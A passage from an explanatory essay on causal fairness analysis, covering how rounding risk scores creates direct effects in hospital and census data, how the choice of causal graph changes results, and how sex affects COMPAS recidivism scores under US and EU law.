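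Plecko and Bareinboim also estimate each patient's contribution to the direct effect, and find that rounding has a large effect on only a small minority. They recommend that the hospital investigate these patients as a subgroup. However, the effect will always be somewhat concentrated, because rounding changes a decision only when changing A moves the score across the threshold. In the experience example, the direct effect of rounding averages 5 points, but it is 95 points for the 10% of women whose decision would change and −5 for the rest. The affected patients may have nothing in common except a score near the threshold.

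The causal graph is also an assumption, and analyses of this database use different graphs. *Mind the Gap* treats chronic illness as a confounder, meaning that race does not influence it. *Task 1* (2024), a mortality analysis on Plecko's website, treats a standard index of chronic illness as a mediator. Any effect of race through chronic illness therefore counts as spurious in the first analysis and indirect in the second. If business necessity covered only one of these paths, the same model could pass under one graph and fail under the other.

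*Task 1* also fills in missing test results with fixed values, such as a normal lactate level of 1. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, its sickest patients may look healthier than they are, and part of the effect of illness will appear to be a direct effect of race. The software that produced the estimates warned that they were probably biased, because about 2% of the probabilities it used were extreme.

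### Government salaries in the census

*Census Dataset Analysis* breaks down the gender pay gap among 20,000 US government employees surveyed in 2018. Men earned an average of $15,054 a year more than women. The analysis attributes $10,891 ± 443 to a direct effect and $5,190 ± 342 to mediators, which include family, education, hours and occupation. Differences in confounders such as age, race and nationality reduced the gap by $1,027 ± 435.

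These figures describe the labels. To study predictions, Plecko and Bareinboim trained a model to estimate whether an employee earns more than $50,000, roughly the median, and imagined a department that pays a signing bonus to everyone with a score above one half. The direct effect, which is the hardest to defend, favoured men, and rounding the scores to yes-or-no decisions significantly increased it. The indirect effect also favoured men, but rounding did not significantly change it. The spurious effects were not significantly different from zero.

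The imagined investigators require the department to remove the direct effect of rounding, which would still leave the direct effect of gender in the score. Men would remain more likely to receive the bonus than women with the same recorded education, job and family. The gap would be about as large as the existing gap in their chances of earning a high salary. By the paper's standards, this remedy is enough only if business necessity covers the direct effect of gender, which few people would accept.

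The size of that effect depends on which variables the survey recorded. If, among employees with the same occupation code and hours, more of the senior ones are men, part of the $10,891 reflects promotion rather than unequal pay for the same job. The gap would still exist, but this would change what the department needed to fix.

### Sex as an input to risk scores

The data scientist Allen Downey repeated ProPublica's comparison for men and women instead of racial groups. He found that at every level of COMPAS risk, women were less likely than men to be arrested for another crime. The scores therefore did not fully account for the difference in rearrest between men and women.

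If the scores are right on average at each level, they overstate women's risk and understate men's. The predicted gap between the sexes would then be too small, and ITV would usually be negative. An auditor who looked only for added gaps would miss the harm to women, who could face stricter conditions than their records justify. Using sex more fully in the prediction would widen the gap and correct the error. A separate threshold for women would also use this information.

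Both changes would use a protected attribute directly, which the US doctrine of disparate treatment can prohibit even when doing so makes predictions more accurate. In 2016, however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's complaint that the COMPAS score used at his sentencing took his sex into account. The court reasoned that including sex made the scores more accurate and did not serve a discriminatory purpose.

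European law is stricter about insurance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums from December 2012. Leaving sex out can add a gap, as leaving out race did in the red-car example.
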